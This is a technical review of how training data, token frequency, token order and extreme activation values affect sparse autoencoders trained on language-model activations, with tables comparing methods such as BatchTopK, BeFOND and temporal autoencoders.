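The team ran the matching twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. Latents can still differ in real ways and exceed this threshold. In the earlier absorption example, the "short" latent that had taken on "starts with S" has a decoder similarity of 0.71 to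 the pure "short" direction, just above the threshold.

By this test, the smaller runs had learned few of the reference's latents:

| Language model | Method | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
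| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | L1 | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK on Qwen with 50 million vectors, 18% of latents pass at 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. The percentages trend upward with more data at all three thresholds.

Ghosh and colleagues also report how often the two matchings agree on a partner, regardless of similarity. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the rate was already 67% at 5 million vectors, but this means little because the matched latents can respond to different things. In one such pair, with an average similarity below 0.2, the small run's latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner responded to LaTeX code and mathematical formatting. In another, with a similarity around 0.5, a latent for medical vocabulary was matched with one for mathematics and code.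 The only example pair whose latents had the same meaning was the one above 0.8, where both responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

Two of these three pairs have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would almost never happen if the runs had started from independent random weights. The runs probably started from the same random weights, in which case some pairs match because neither latent has moved far from its starting point. Runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

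It is also unclear how high the share could go. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose, is the source of the matching method and found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in one large autoencoder. Ghosh and colleagues report no second run on 500 million vectors, so 29% may be far below the maximum or fairly close to it.

### Less data or shorter training?

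A smaller budget could give different latents because the autoencoder saw fewer vectors or because it took fewer gradient steps. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of steps fixed and that they used each vector once, in batches of 2,048. These statements conflict, because 5 million vectors fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000.

The schedule raised the L1 penalty over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would have ended at about half the intended λ. In the reference runs on Gemma with 16,384 latents, λ = 0.06 gave an L0 of 84 and λ = 0.03 gave 271. The 5-million run at λ = 0.06 had an L0 of 83, which suggests that the full penalty applied. If so, either the run took more than 5,000 steps, by reusing vectors or using smaller batches, or the team shortened the warm-up.

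The rise in shared latents could therefore come partly from longer training, not only from more data. Separating the two causes would require training on the same 5 million vectors and on 500 million, each for 244,000 steps. The distinction matters less for a team that uses each vector once at a fixed batch size, because more data then always means more steps.

The paper's theorem does not identify the cause of a mismatch either. It applies to two runs, one on all the data and one on a fixed random fraction, such as 1%, as the total amount of data grows without limit. Both average losses then approach the same function, so the two dictionaries must converge if training finds the minimum and all the best solutions have the same latents apart from their order. A mismatch at 5 million vectors could mean that the sample is too small, that training stopped short of the minimum, or that several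 different dictionaries are equally good. Even dictionaries that converge can contain wrong latents, because the synthetic experiments show that wrong latents can have a lower loss than the correct ones.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing a training budget that fits the intended use, and checking reproducibility when studying individual latents. The first recommendation has good support for reconstruction. For a scientific claim about one latent, 50 million vectors look too few, whichever explanation is right.

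### Random or diverse vectors

When training uses only 1% of the vectors, choosing them carefully might help. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far. This method tends to select long vectors, because they are far from most others. For example, if it has chosen (1, 0) and the candidates are (0, 1) and (0, 3), it selects (0, 3), which is 3.2 from (1, 0) rather than 1.4, even though both candidates point in the same direction.

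On Gemma, the average norm of the selected vectors was 28.8% higher than that of the full stream at the 5-million budget and 18.9% higher at 50 million. Random selection left the average norm unchanged. Autoencoders trained on the diverse sets had worse reconstructions, especially at small budgets, but higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons.

Some of that second advantage probably comes from sparsity. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma with 16,384 latents and 50 million vectors:

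| Selection | Target L0 | Measured L0 | Automated interpretability | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 80 | 0.835 | 0.985 |
| Diverse | 80 | 58 | 0.853 | 0.979 |
| Random | 160 | 160 | 0.778 | 0.990 |
| Diverse | 160 | 116 | 0.811 | 0.985 |

BatchTopK learns its activation threshold during training. A threshold learned on unusually long vectors is probably too high for ordinary ones, so fewer latents activate in testing. Sparser dictionaries trained on randomly selected text also score higher here. Interpolating between the two random-selection runs gives a score of about 0.81 at an L0 of 116, the same as diverse selection.

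This doesn't explain every case. In the Matryoshka dictionaries with 65,536 latents and 5 million vectors, diverse selection scored 0.843 at an L0 of 100, while random selection scored 0.772 at an L0 of 80 and 0.785 at an L0 of 159. Still, a fair comparison would match the measured L0. Random selection is the safer default because it reconstructs better and requires no search. Dividing every vector by its length before selecting would remove the preference for long vectors and show whether diversity of direction helps.

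### A natural-gradient method

Rare features are one reason to expect training to need a lot of data. A feature active on 0.001% of tokens appears about 50 times among 5 million random vectors and 5,000 times among 500 million. It also learns slowly. If an isolated feature is active with probability ρ, ordinary gradient descent updates its decoder direction in proportion to ρ, so the error in the direction after time $t$ shrinks as

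$$e^{-\eta\rho t},$$

where η is the learning rate. A feature active on 0.01% of tokens then takes 1,000 times as long as one active on 10% to make the same proportional progress.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, propose BeFOND, a method that divides out this factor. A natural gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities, rather than by how far the parameters move. With the factor removed, and under idealised conditions, every direction's error shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$, however rare the feature is. BeFOND also replaces the one-pass encoder with an iterative solver.

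The team trained it on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with the first Gemma suite. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND matched the suite's accuracy at detecting a concept from one latent after about 6 million tokens. The suite's dictionary of that width had used 8 billion. The table gives the best scores at the end of training, including those on RAVEL, a test of whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone:

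| Method (524,288 latents) | Training tokens | One-latent accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka also roughly matched the suite with 160 times fewer tokens, and neither uses a natural gradient, so most of the apparent reduction in data is not specific to BeFOND. BeFOND's own contribution is the further gain in the last row, which is large on RAVEL and small in one-latent accuracy. The gain in one-latent accuracy also depends on width. At 16,384 latents, the suite's best dictionary scored 0.773 and BeFOND scored 0.771. The suite's 131,072-latent dictionary reached 0.781, so comparing against its 524,288-latent dictionary slightly overstates how well the newer methods did.

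The autoencoders being compared differ in more than the amount of training data. Vafaii and colleagues trained all their own autoencoders on text from the Pile, using whitened vectors, which are transformed to have equal variance in every direction. The Gemma suite used unwhitened vectors and Google's private text. The figures of 6 and 50 million tokens count only the tokens that trained the dictionary. The whitening step used statistics from 500 million tokens, though a much smaller sample would probably be enough.

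BeFOND needs less data but more computation. On eight H200 graphics processors, a million tokens took 989 seconds at the largest width, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At those speeds, 50 million tokens take about 14 hours with BeFOND and one with BatchTopK, so BeFOND is worth using only when vectors are scarce or hard to produce. The tests measure what the latents can do, so matching the Gemma suite's scores does not mean that BeFOND found the same latents.

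### Web text and chat text

The kind of text can matter more than the amount. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used 400 million tokens from the Pile, and the other used 400 million from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 latents and the same L1 settings. They also put the Pile text into the model's chat format, so that the formatting tokens alone would not explain a difference.

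| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

The autoencoder trained on web text and the one trained on chats each used more latents and explained less variance on the other's training text. Training on chat data worsens performance on web text about as much as it improves performance on chats.

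The harder test was whether a dictionary could rebuild the refusal direction from a few understandable latents, as a useful one should. Arditi and colleagues had computed this direction from activation vectors at the last token of each request, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing the direction makes a chat model much less likely to refuse.

The chat-trained autoencoder did this far better. The Pile-trained autoencoder needed more than 32 latents to approximate the direction as well as the chat-trained one did with a single latent. The chat-trained autoencoder's most important latent for the direction responded to the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest latent in the Pile-trained autoencoder responded to harmful words, such as "bomb". Removing the chat latent's direction throughout the model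 reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that a dictionary of this width learns no latent for them. A wider dictionary might therefore help too, though they did not test this. They trained only one autoencoder per dataset, on one very small model, with a method that newer suites have mostly abandoned. The difference on this task is large enough that a different seed seems unlikely to reverse it, but its size may not be the same for other models and training methods.

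*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) continued training Gemma Scope autoencoders for five middle layers on the same chat collection. Prediction loss hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98, which reduced the share of the reconstruction's squared length outside that direction from about 26% to 4%. The original autoencoders had already captured most of the direction, so training on web text had done less harm than in the Qwen experiment. The result also suggests that a team can adapt a released autoencoder instead of training a new one.

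In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder latents could detect harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. Linear probes on the full activation vectors outperformed both the original Gemma Scope dictionaries and versions fine-tuned on chats. The probes scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The vectors therefore contained the necessary information, but fine-tuning on chats did not concentrate enough of it in the latents.

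### Specialist text and the model's own replies

The same reasoning applies to other domains. Kissane and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who added synthetic text about bioweapons to an ordinary training mix. The autoencoder learned more latents about bioweapons, and classifiers built on its latents improved. Kissane and colleagues also cite Drori, who extracted latents for biology and mathematics with several methods, including training autoencoders directly on those domains.

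Oversampling fits the earlier view that training allocates latents among features. If the training mix makes the relevant documents 50 times as common, missing one of their features adds about 50 times as much to the average error, so that feature is much more likely to be assigned a latent. However, ordinary features become less frequent, and a very narrow corpus may lead a wide dictionary to split the corpus's few subjects into fine distinctions. Mixing specialist text with general text limits both problems.

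Even a latent that seems to capture a general concept may depend on the domain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests how well latents for Gemma 2 indicate whether the model recognises that a question is answerable. Probes on the residual stream outperformed the latents within one dataset, and the latents performed inconsistently on other datasets. A team that trains on specialist text should therefore test the latents on text outside the specialty before giving them general names.

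For chat models, researchers can also choose between conversations from any source and replies from the model under study, which match what the model will process in use. The second Gemma suite included such replies, but the experiments on refusal give little evidence about their value. LmSys contains replies from many different chatbots, which Kissane and colleagues mention as something a later version might improve.

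An autoencoder trained on the LmSys requests alone, about 100 million tokens with no replies, still reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile. The requests were therefore enough for most of what this test measures. But the direction comes from the last token of a request, before the reply begins, so the test could hardly measure how good an autoencoder's latents for replies are. A fair test would have to compare autoencoders trained on several sources of replies, using features that appear while the model is answering, such as a change of plan or an invented fact.

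### From base models to fine-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict text, and further training turns it into a chat or instruction model. If a dictionary trained on the base model also worked on every model made from it this way, there would be no need to train a separate dictionary for each one.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the text, Kissane and colleagues trained two more autoencoders, this time on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B. The one trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an autoencoder trained on the chat model with Pile text, so for this task the choice of text mattered more than the version of the model.

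He and colleagues tested the transfer with 64 residual-stream autoencoders that they had trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B with general text. They applied these to the instruction-tuned model's activations on 4,000 chat histories, and only those at the last layer got clearly worse. At layer 15, replacing activations with the wider dictionary's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.090 on the instruction model, compared with 0.162 on the base model. They warn that the smaller increase does not mean the dictionary fits the instruction model better, because the chat task may be less sensitive to errors.

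Researchers rely on this transfer in practice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using documents like its pretraining text, and then used the autoencoder to study chats with fine-tuned versions of the model.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well on average and still lack latents for some behaviours that fine-tuning introduces. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies an autoencoder trained on a base model to an instruction model. The refusal direction broke down into latents for hedging, official language, politeness and apology, plus one for the word "As" that opens the refusals. Only the "As" latent produced the word that carried the causal effect. The dictionary had no latent for confabulation, the confident invention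 of false answers. The instruction model may have no such feature, or the autoencoder may have missed it because nothing in the base model or its training text led it to learn one. Training a second dictionary on the instruction model's own answers could help distinguish these explanations.

### Longer contexts

He and colleagues also tested two layer-15 autoencoders, trained on contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. The error grew at later positions and levelled off towards the end. Over the last 1,024 tokens it was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55.

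L0 could rise because the team had replaced the strict TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training. The extra active latents probably kept the error from growing more, so the 12% slightly understates the loss of quality at a given sparsity.

The long documents also came from a different collection, so some of the increase may be due to their subject or style. Gao and colleagues found with 64-token contexts that later positions are harder to reconstruct even within the training length, so an autoencoder trained on full-length documents might show some of the same increase.

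An error 12% higher is tolerable for general inspection of long documents. But the dictionary could be missing features that exist only in long contexts, such as a reference to something thousands of tokens earlier, and their absence would barely affect the average error. He et al. expect that a little fine-tuning on long documents would improve the dictionaries, but they left that experiment for later.

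## What trained autoencoders learn about frequent tokens

The corpus also determines how often each token appears in an autoencoder's training data. In a million activation vectors, a token that makes up 5% of the text, roughly the share of "the" in English, supplies 50,000 vectors from thousands of contexts, while a token that makes up 0.0005% supplies five. With batches of 4,096, the common token appears about 205 times per batch and the rare one about once every 49 batches.

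Training minimises the total squared error, so the common token counts 10,000 times as much as the rare one. If the autoencoder leaves a squared error of 1 on every vector, the common token contributes 50,000 to the total and the rare one contributes 5. Cutting the common token's contribution by 1% lowers the total by 500, which is 100 times the reduction from reconstructing the rare token perfectly.

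This weighting favours latents that reconstruct common tokens, which usually aren't the latents researchers are looking for. It isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the language model also processes common tokens more often.

### The same token in different contexts

For a given token $t$, let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ be the average of its vectors at one layer. Each of its vectors is then

$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_t + \mathbf{c},$$

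where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ is the same in every context and $\mathbf{c}$ varies. Suppose a token has the vectors (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1) in four contexts. Their average is (3, 0, 0), so the fixed part accounts for 9 of each vector's squared length of 10. A latent pointing along (1, 0, 0) can remove 9 from the error on all four vectors, while a latent pointing along (0, 1, 0) can remove only 1, and only from the first. Training therefore has a strong reason to learn the token before its contexts.

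The two parts are hard to separate for a rare token. If a token appears only five times, the average of its vectors still contains much of what those contexts happened to share, such as a subject or a writer's style.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) measured how much of a prompt's final activation vector is determined by its last token. They compared the final vectors of 38,000 prompts with the vectors that single tokens produce after only a start-of-text marker. In every model and layer they tested, the closest single-token vector came from the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical form of it, more than 20% of the time. By chance, this would happen about once in 256,000 prompts for Google's Gemma 2B, which has a 256,000-token vocabulary. Still, another token's vector was often closer. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full-context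 vector throughout the network.

The varying part can be small and still matter, since it can separate different senses of a word, as with "left" in BERT.

### Latents that rebuild common tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that between 35% and 45% of the latents in a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. To find these latents, they ran short token sequences through the model and recorded which latents activated. At layer 8, 76% of latents responded to some token on its own. They also labelled the first 21 latents at that layer by hand and found that 13 responded to one token, such as "told" or "recipe", or to a small set of tokens.

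The autoencoders also reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones and used fewer active latents, as would be expected if they had memorised the common tokens. In wider dictionaries, each latent responded to fewer tokens.

The test probably counts some broader latents as token latents, because a latent for cooking, for example, would also respond to "recipe" on its own. But a minority of layer-8 latents did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these appeared to have more interesting meanings.

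### Adding a lookup table

The remedy that Dooms and Wilhelm propose is to store one vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary and add it to the output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d + \boldsymbol{\ell}_t .$$

The encoder is unchanged. In the four-context example, a lookup vector of (3, 0, 0) would leave only the context parts for the latents to reconstruct. Each lookup vector starts as half of the vector that its token produces on its own, and training adjusts it from there. Training updates a lookup vector only when its token appears, so the table needs a learning rate up to 100 times that of the rest of the autoencoder.

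On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table were about 25% sparser at the same error, using, for example, 30 active latents instead of 40. TopK autoencoders with the table matched the final quality of ordinary ones 6 to 10 times faster, and the table added only 3% to 5% to training time. On Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, the table reduced the damage to predictions by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20. The Pythia runs used only 70 million tokens, so the gains might shrink with longer training.

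The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the table adds many parameters. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the table has 39 million parameters, twice as many as the 12,288-latent autoencoder it is added to. An ordinary autoencoder with the same total number of parameters would be a fairer baseline.

There is weaker evidence that the remaining latents are more interesting. Fewer than 5% of them responded to a single token. In a blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each of five autoencoders for complexity, from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep meaning. Adding the table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 for the TopK autoencoder and from 1.1 to 2.9 for the one trained with an L1 penalty. However, a public autoencoder without a table scored 2.5, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the results preliminary because the sample is small. About two-thirds of the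 first 25 latents in a TopK autoencoder with a table still responded to parts of words or short token patterns, so the table may partly shift the problem from single tokens to pairs and triples.

### The case that these latents are real

A latent that responds to a token may still represent something the language model uses. Some latents respond to a token only in a certain kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose. Bricken and colleagues regarded these "token in context" latents as real features of their one-layer model.

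A model might need such combinations to predict some words. Suppose it had one feature for "the" and another for mathematics, each raising the scores of certain next words. Neither would help much with a word that often follows "the" in mathematics but is uncommon both after "the" in general and in mathematics in general. A feature for the combination could raise that word's score directly. If the model has such a feature, splitting the latent into a token part and a context part would hide a unit of the model's computation.

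Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested latents that respond to one word and its variants. They subtracted each latent's contribution from the activation vector, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much the word's score as the next token changed. In 178 of 208 layers, the score fell significantly more than it did for comparable latents.

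Some of that effect could be almost automatic. The researchers chose latents whose decoder directions resemble a token's input embedding, and GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix to read tokens and to score predictions, so removing such a direction tends to lower the token's score. But when Cho and colleagues used controls that resembled an embedding just as closely, the effect remained significant in eight of the nine settings they checked. The latents thus seem to have a real but usually small effect on predictions. Among latents for ordinary nouns, only 13% changed the score by more than 0.1.

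In the first layer of GPT-2 small, 67% of these latents stood for words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 6% for words in the top 1,000. The share for the top 1,000 may be low because a very common word gets many latents, each for a different kind of context. Another possible explanation is that the definition of these latents requires the strongest activation to be well above the second strongest, which may exclude a latent that responds equally to every "the".

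### Why the counts differ so much

The same study reports that single-token latents are 46 times rarer in Llama Scope (Llama 3.1 8B) than in Gemma Scope (Gemma 2 9B). This ratio is weak evidence because it rests on very few latents. Cho and colleagues divide the number of such latents in all layers by the width of a single layer's autoencoder, which is 16,384 for Gemma Scope and 32,768 for Llama Scope. Their 0.14% for Gemma therefore corresponds to about 23 latents, and a share 46 times smaller corresponds to one latent in Llama Scope.

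The two suites also differ in language model, tokeniser, training text and dictionary width. The method that produced the count misses most single-token latents in Llama Scope, because He and colleagues' conversion from TopK to a fixed threshold changed the pattern of activations. A second method, which uses only decoder directions, found 2,872 of these latents. All of them activated on the expected token at least once, and removing them lowered the token's score in 88% of cases. This method can't measure the true share either, because it is designed to select at most about 1% of each layer. The paper presents the 46-fold gap only as a rough bound.

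Even within one set of autoencoders, the count depends just as much on the definition. Layer 8 of GPT-2 small has only one such latent under the strict definition, which requires a whole word and one dominant activation. Dooms and Wilhelm tested only whether a token on its own triggers the latent, and estimated that over a third of the latents in that set reconstruct common tokens.

After a latent was removed, the token stayed close to its original rank among the model's candidate predictions 96% to 98% of the time in Llama Scope, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. Other directions in the Llama vectors apparently carry much of the same information. The figure for Gemma 3 1B was 91%, however, so not every Gemma model differs this much from Llama.

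### When a "reasoning" latent detects a few words

Latents that depend on particular tokens can mislead researchers looking for broader concepts. To find latents for reasoning, researchers often compare activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text, then pick the latents that differ most. But step-by-step solutions also use words like "wait" and "let" more often, so the latents they pick may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

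In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined the top 100 candidate reasoning features in each of 14 main settings, using two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained for reasoning. Depending on the setting, 30% to 78% of the candidates had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. Much of that range comes from the choice of text. The share was 30% to 52% on difficult mathematics problems and 63% to 78% on general questions.

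They then inserted the tokens most associated with each latent into ordinary text, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of candidates, though some rose only slightly. The effects were weaker on Gemma 2. For 248 candidates whose activation did not rise, another language model wrote ordinary text that activated them and reworded the reasoning text so that it no longer activated them. None met the standard for a genuine reasoning latent, but the standard was strict. A latent for one step of reasoning, expressed in one typical way, would probably fail it too.

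Sparsity itself can favour such cues. Ma and colleagues model reasoning text as a fixed cue plus variation spread evenly over many directions. With an L1 penalty and directions at right angles, each activation shrinks by λ/2, as derived earlier, and those below λ/2 become zero. Suppose λ = 0.5, and the cue and the variation both have a typical size of 1. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75. If the variation covers 100 directions, each component is typically only 0.1, and about 99% of the components fall below the threshold of 0.25. The code retains less than 1.5% of the variation's squared size.

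The same calculation applies to a token and its contexts. The fixed part of the token's vector corresponds to the cue, and training recovers it easily. In the calculation, the variation has no structure, but real contexts fall into recurring kinds, such as legal or mathematical text, and a latent can represent one of these kinds with a single direction.

### Training losses that use token order

A standard autoencoder processes each vector separately, and shuffling removes most information about which vectors were neighbours. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual loss amounts to assuming that the latents at one position are independent of those at every other. In the language models studied, up to 80% of a vector's variance lay in directions spanned by the previous 500 vectors. The assumption is clearly wrong, even though some of this overlap may come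 from token identity, since 500 tokens of English usually include earlier copies of any common word.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, add a term that rewards some latents for staying similar between adjacent tokens. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for these "high-level" latents, which must also reconstruct the vector on their own, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Training loads each vector together with the one before it and shuffles the pairs. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the extra term is

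$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}}},$$

plus a mirrored version with the two tokens' roles swapped. Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the high-level activations for the later token of pair $i$ and the earlier token of pair $j$.

With three pairs, a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs, the term shown is 0.64. If the high-level latents had the same activations on all text, every similarity would be 1 and the term would be 1.10, so the loss discourages latents that are smooth only because they never change. When Bhalla and colleagues instead used a plain penalty on the difference between neighbours, the latents carried less information about subject and context.

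On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal autoencoder explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK, and had the same automated interpretability score. Its latents were better for identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. The improvement in matching tokens to questions is to be expected, since the extra loss term trains neighbouring tokens to have similar representations. In tests on Pythia-160M, pairing each token with a random one from the previous 25, instead of its direct neighbour, improved accuracy on context by 0.11 but reduced accuracy on syntax by 0.10.

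Lubana and colleagues take an approach closer to the lookup table. Their method uses attention to predict part of each vector from the preceding ones, then applies a sparse code to the remainder. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as BatchTopK. The predicted part followed the events in a story, while ordinary latents mostly grouped tokens by word. But the predicted part is not sparse, so a person can't read it as a short list of active latents. The attention module can also add about a billion parameters.

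*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* has a much smaller addition, a single learned number $\gamma$ for each latent. The decoder uses a running state

$$h_t = \gamma\,h_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the latent's ordinary activation at token $t$. If $\gamma$ is 0, this is a standard autoencoder. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an activation of 10 adds 1 to the state, and 0.12 of that is left 20 tokens later. Training must use unbroken sequences, here 256 tokens long.

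This design explained 73% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, the same as BatchTopK and more than the temporal autoencoder's 70%. In the same comparison, the temporal autoencoder's two preset groups did not differ clearly in how long their signals lasted. Learned values of $\gamma$ predicted that duration much better than the groups did. The slowest 1% of latents tracked the subject of a passage but were harder to explain from single tokens, with an automated interpretability score of 0.79 against 0.89 for the fastest half.

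Most latents still learned short timescales, even though training could have lengthened them. This suggests that the preference for local patterns comes partly from the activation vectors, not only from a loss that ignores token order. But the experiment did not change how often each token appeared, so it can't show how much of the preference comes from the corpus's uneven token frequencies.

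## Extreme activation values and dead latents

Some properties of activation vectors cause problems regardless of the text the vectors come from. In many language models, the vectors for a few tokens have extremely large values in a few dimensions, which distorts both autoencoder training and the usual measures of autoencoder quality. In other models, some dimensions are large on every token, which can leave most latents dead before training starts.

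### Massive activations

Researchers call the enormous values on a few tokens "massive activations". They often occur on the first token of a context and can be almost the same whatever the text. Early MLP layers write them into the residual stream, and the tokens with these values then receive a large share of the attention in later layers.

A few tokens with extreme activation values are enough to dominate the variance. Suppose 1% of vectors have a value of 100 along some direction and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. If all the other directions together have a variance of 1, this one accounts for 99% of the total and is the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most.

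In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measured this direction's share of the variance in ten language models. In most of the models, it was between 70% and 99.9% at the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, it was 5% at the input, 93% by the fourth layer, and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M, it stayed at about 4% to 5% throughout, so training creates the dominant direction.

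The language model also depends on this direction, so researchers can't simply delete it. When Delisle and Tan replaced each vector's component along the direction with the average, the prediction loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.6 to 8.4 nats.

### Why explained variance misleads

Let $w$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. Their squares add up, so

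$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dom}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} ,$$

where each FVU on the right is the error in that part divided by the variance in that part. Training pushes hard to get the dominant direction right, because it contributes most to the loss. In these experiments, the error along it was less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w} .$$

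For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the total variance, $w$, is 0.9989, so an autoencoder that reconstructed only that direction would already explain 99.89%. The trained autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The usual FVU therefore understates the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

| Language model | Variance in dominant direction | FVU | FVU outside it |
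|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 |

The short contexts probably exaggerate the effect. They were single Wikipedia paragraphs of at most 128 tokens, so first positions were common. For a public Pythia-160M autoencoder, lengthening the contexts from 128 to 2,049 tokens reduced the direction's share from 88% to 33% and the understatement from a factor of 8 to a factor of 1.5.

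Released suites differ widely in their error outside the dominant direction. For the first Gemma suite, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, this error was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the usual FVU. It was about twice as high as the usual FVU for the second Gemma suite, tested on Gemma 3 1B, and about 99 times as high for *Qwen-Scope* when the test included the very long vectors that the Qwen team had filtered out of the training data. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, an autoencoder explained 77% of the variance on all vectors, but only 67% after the longest 0.8% were removed. Including vectors it was never trained on raised the explained variance, even though its error outside the dominant direction was then 21 times the variance there.

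### Many ways to rebuild one direction

TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are, so many different sets of latents can rebuild the dominant direction equally well. For example, one latent with the direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 100 rebuilds the vector (100, 0, 0) exactly. Two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) also rebuild it exactly, with activations of 83.3 each, because their second components cancel. A second training run might instead learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work just as well. But any latent from the first pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 to any latent from the second, below the 0.7 needed to count as shared.

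These latents also look very important under a common ranking method, which sets each latent to zero and measures how much the language model's prediction loss rises. When one of the pair is set to zero, nothing cancels the other's perpendicular part, the 66.7-unit component at right angles to the dominant direction. Later layers then receive a large signal unrelated to the text. To check that this signal causes the rise in loss, Delisle and Tan took the 50 highest-ranked latents and removed only the perpendicular part of each one's contribution. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss from removing the whole latent.

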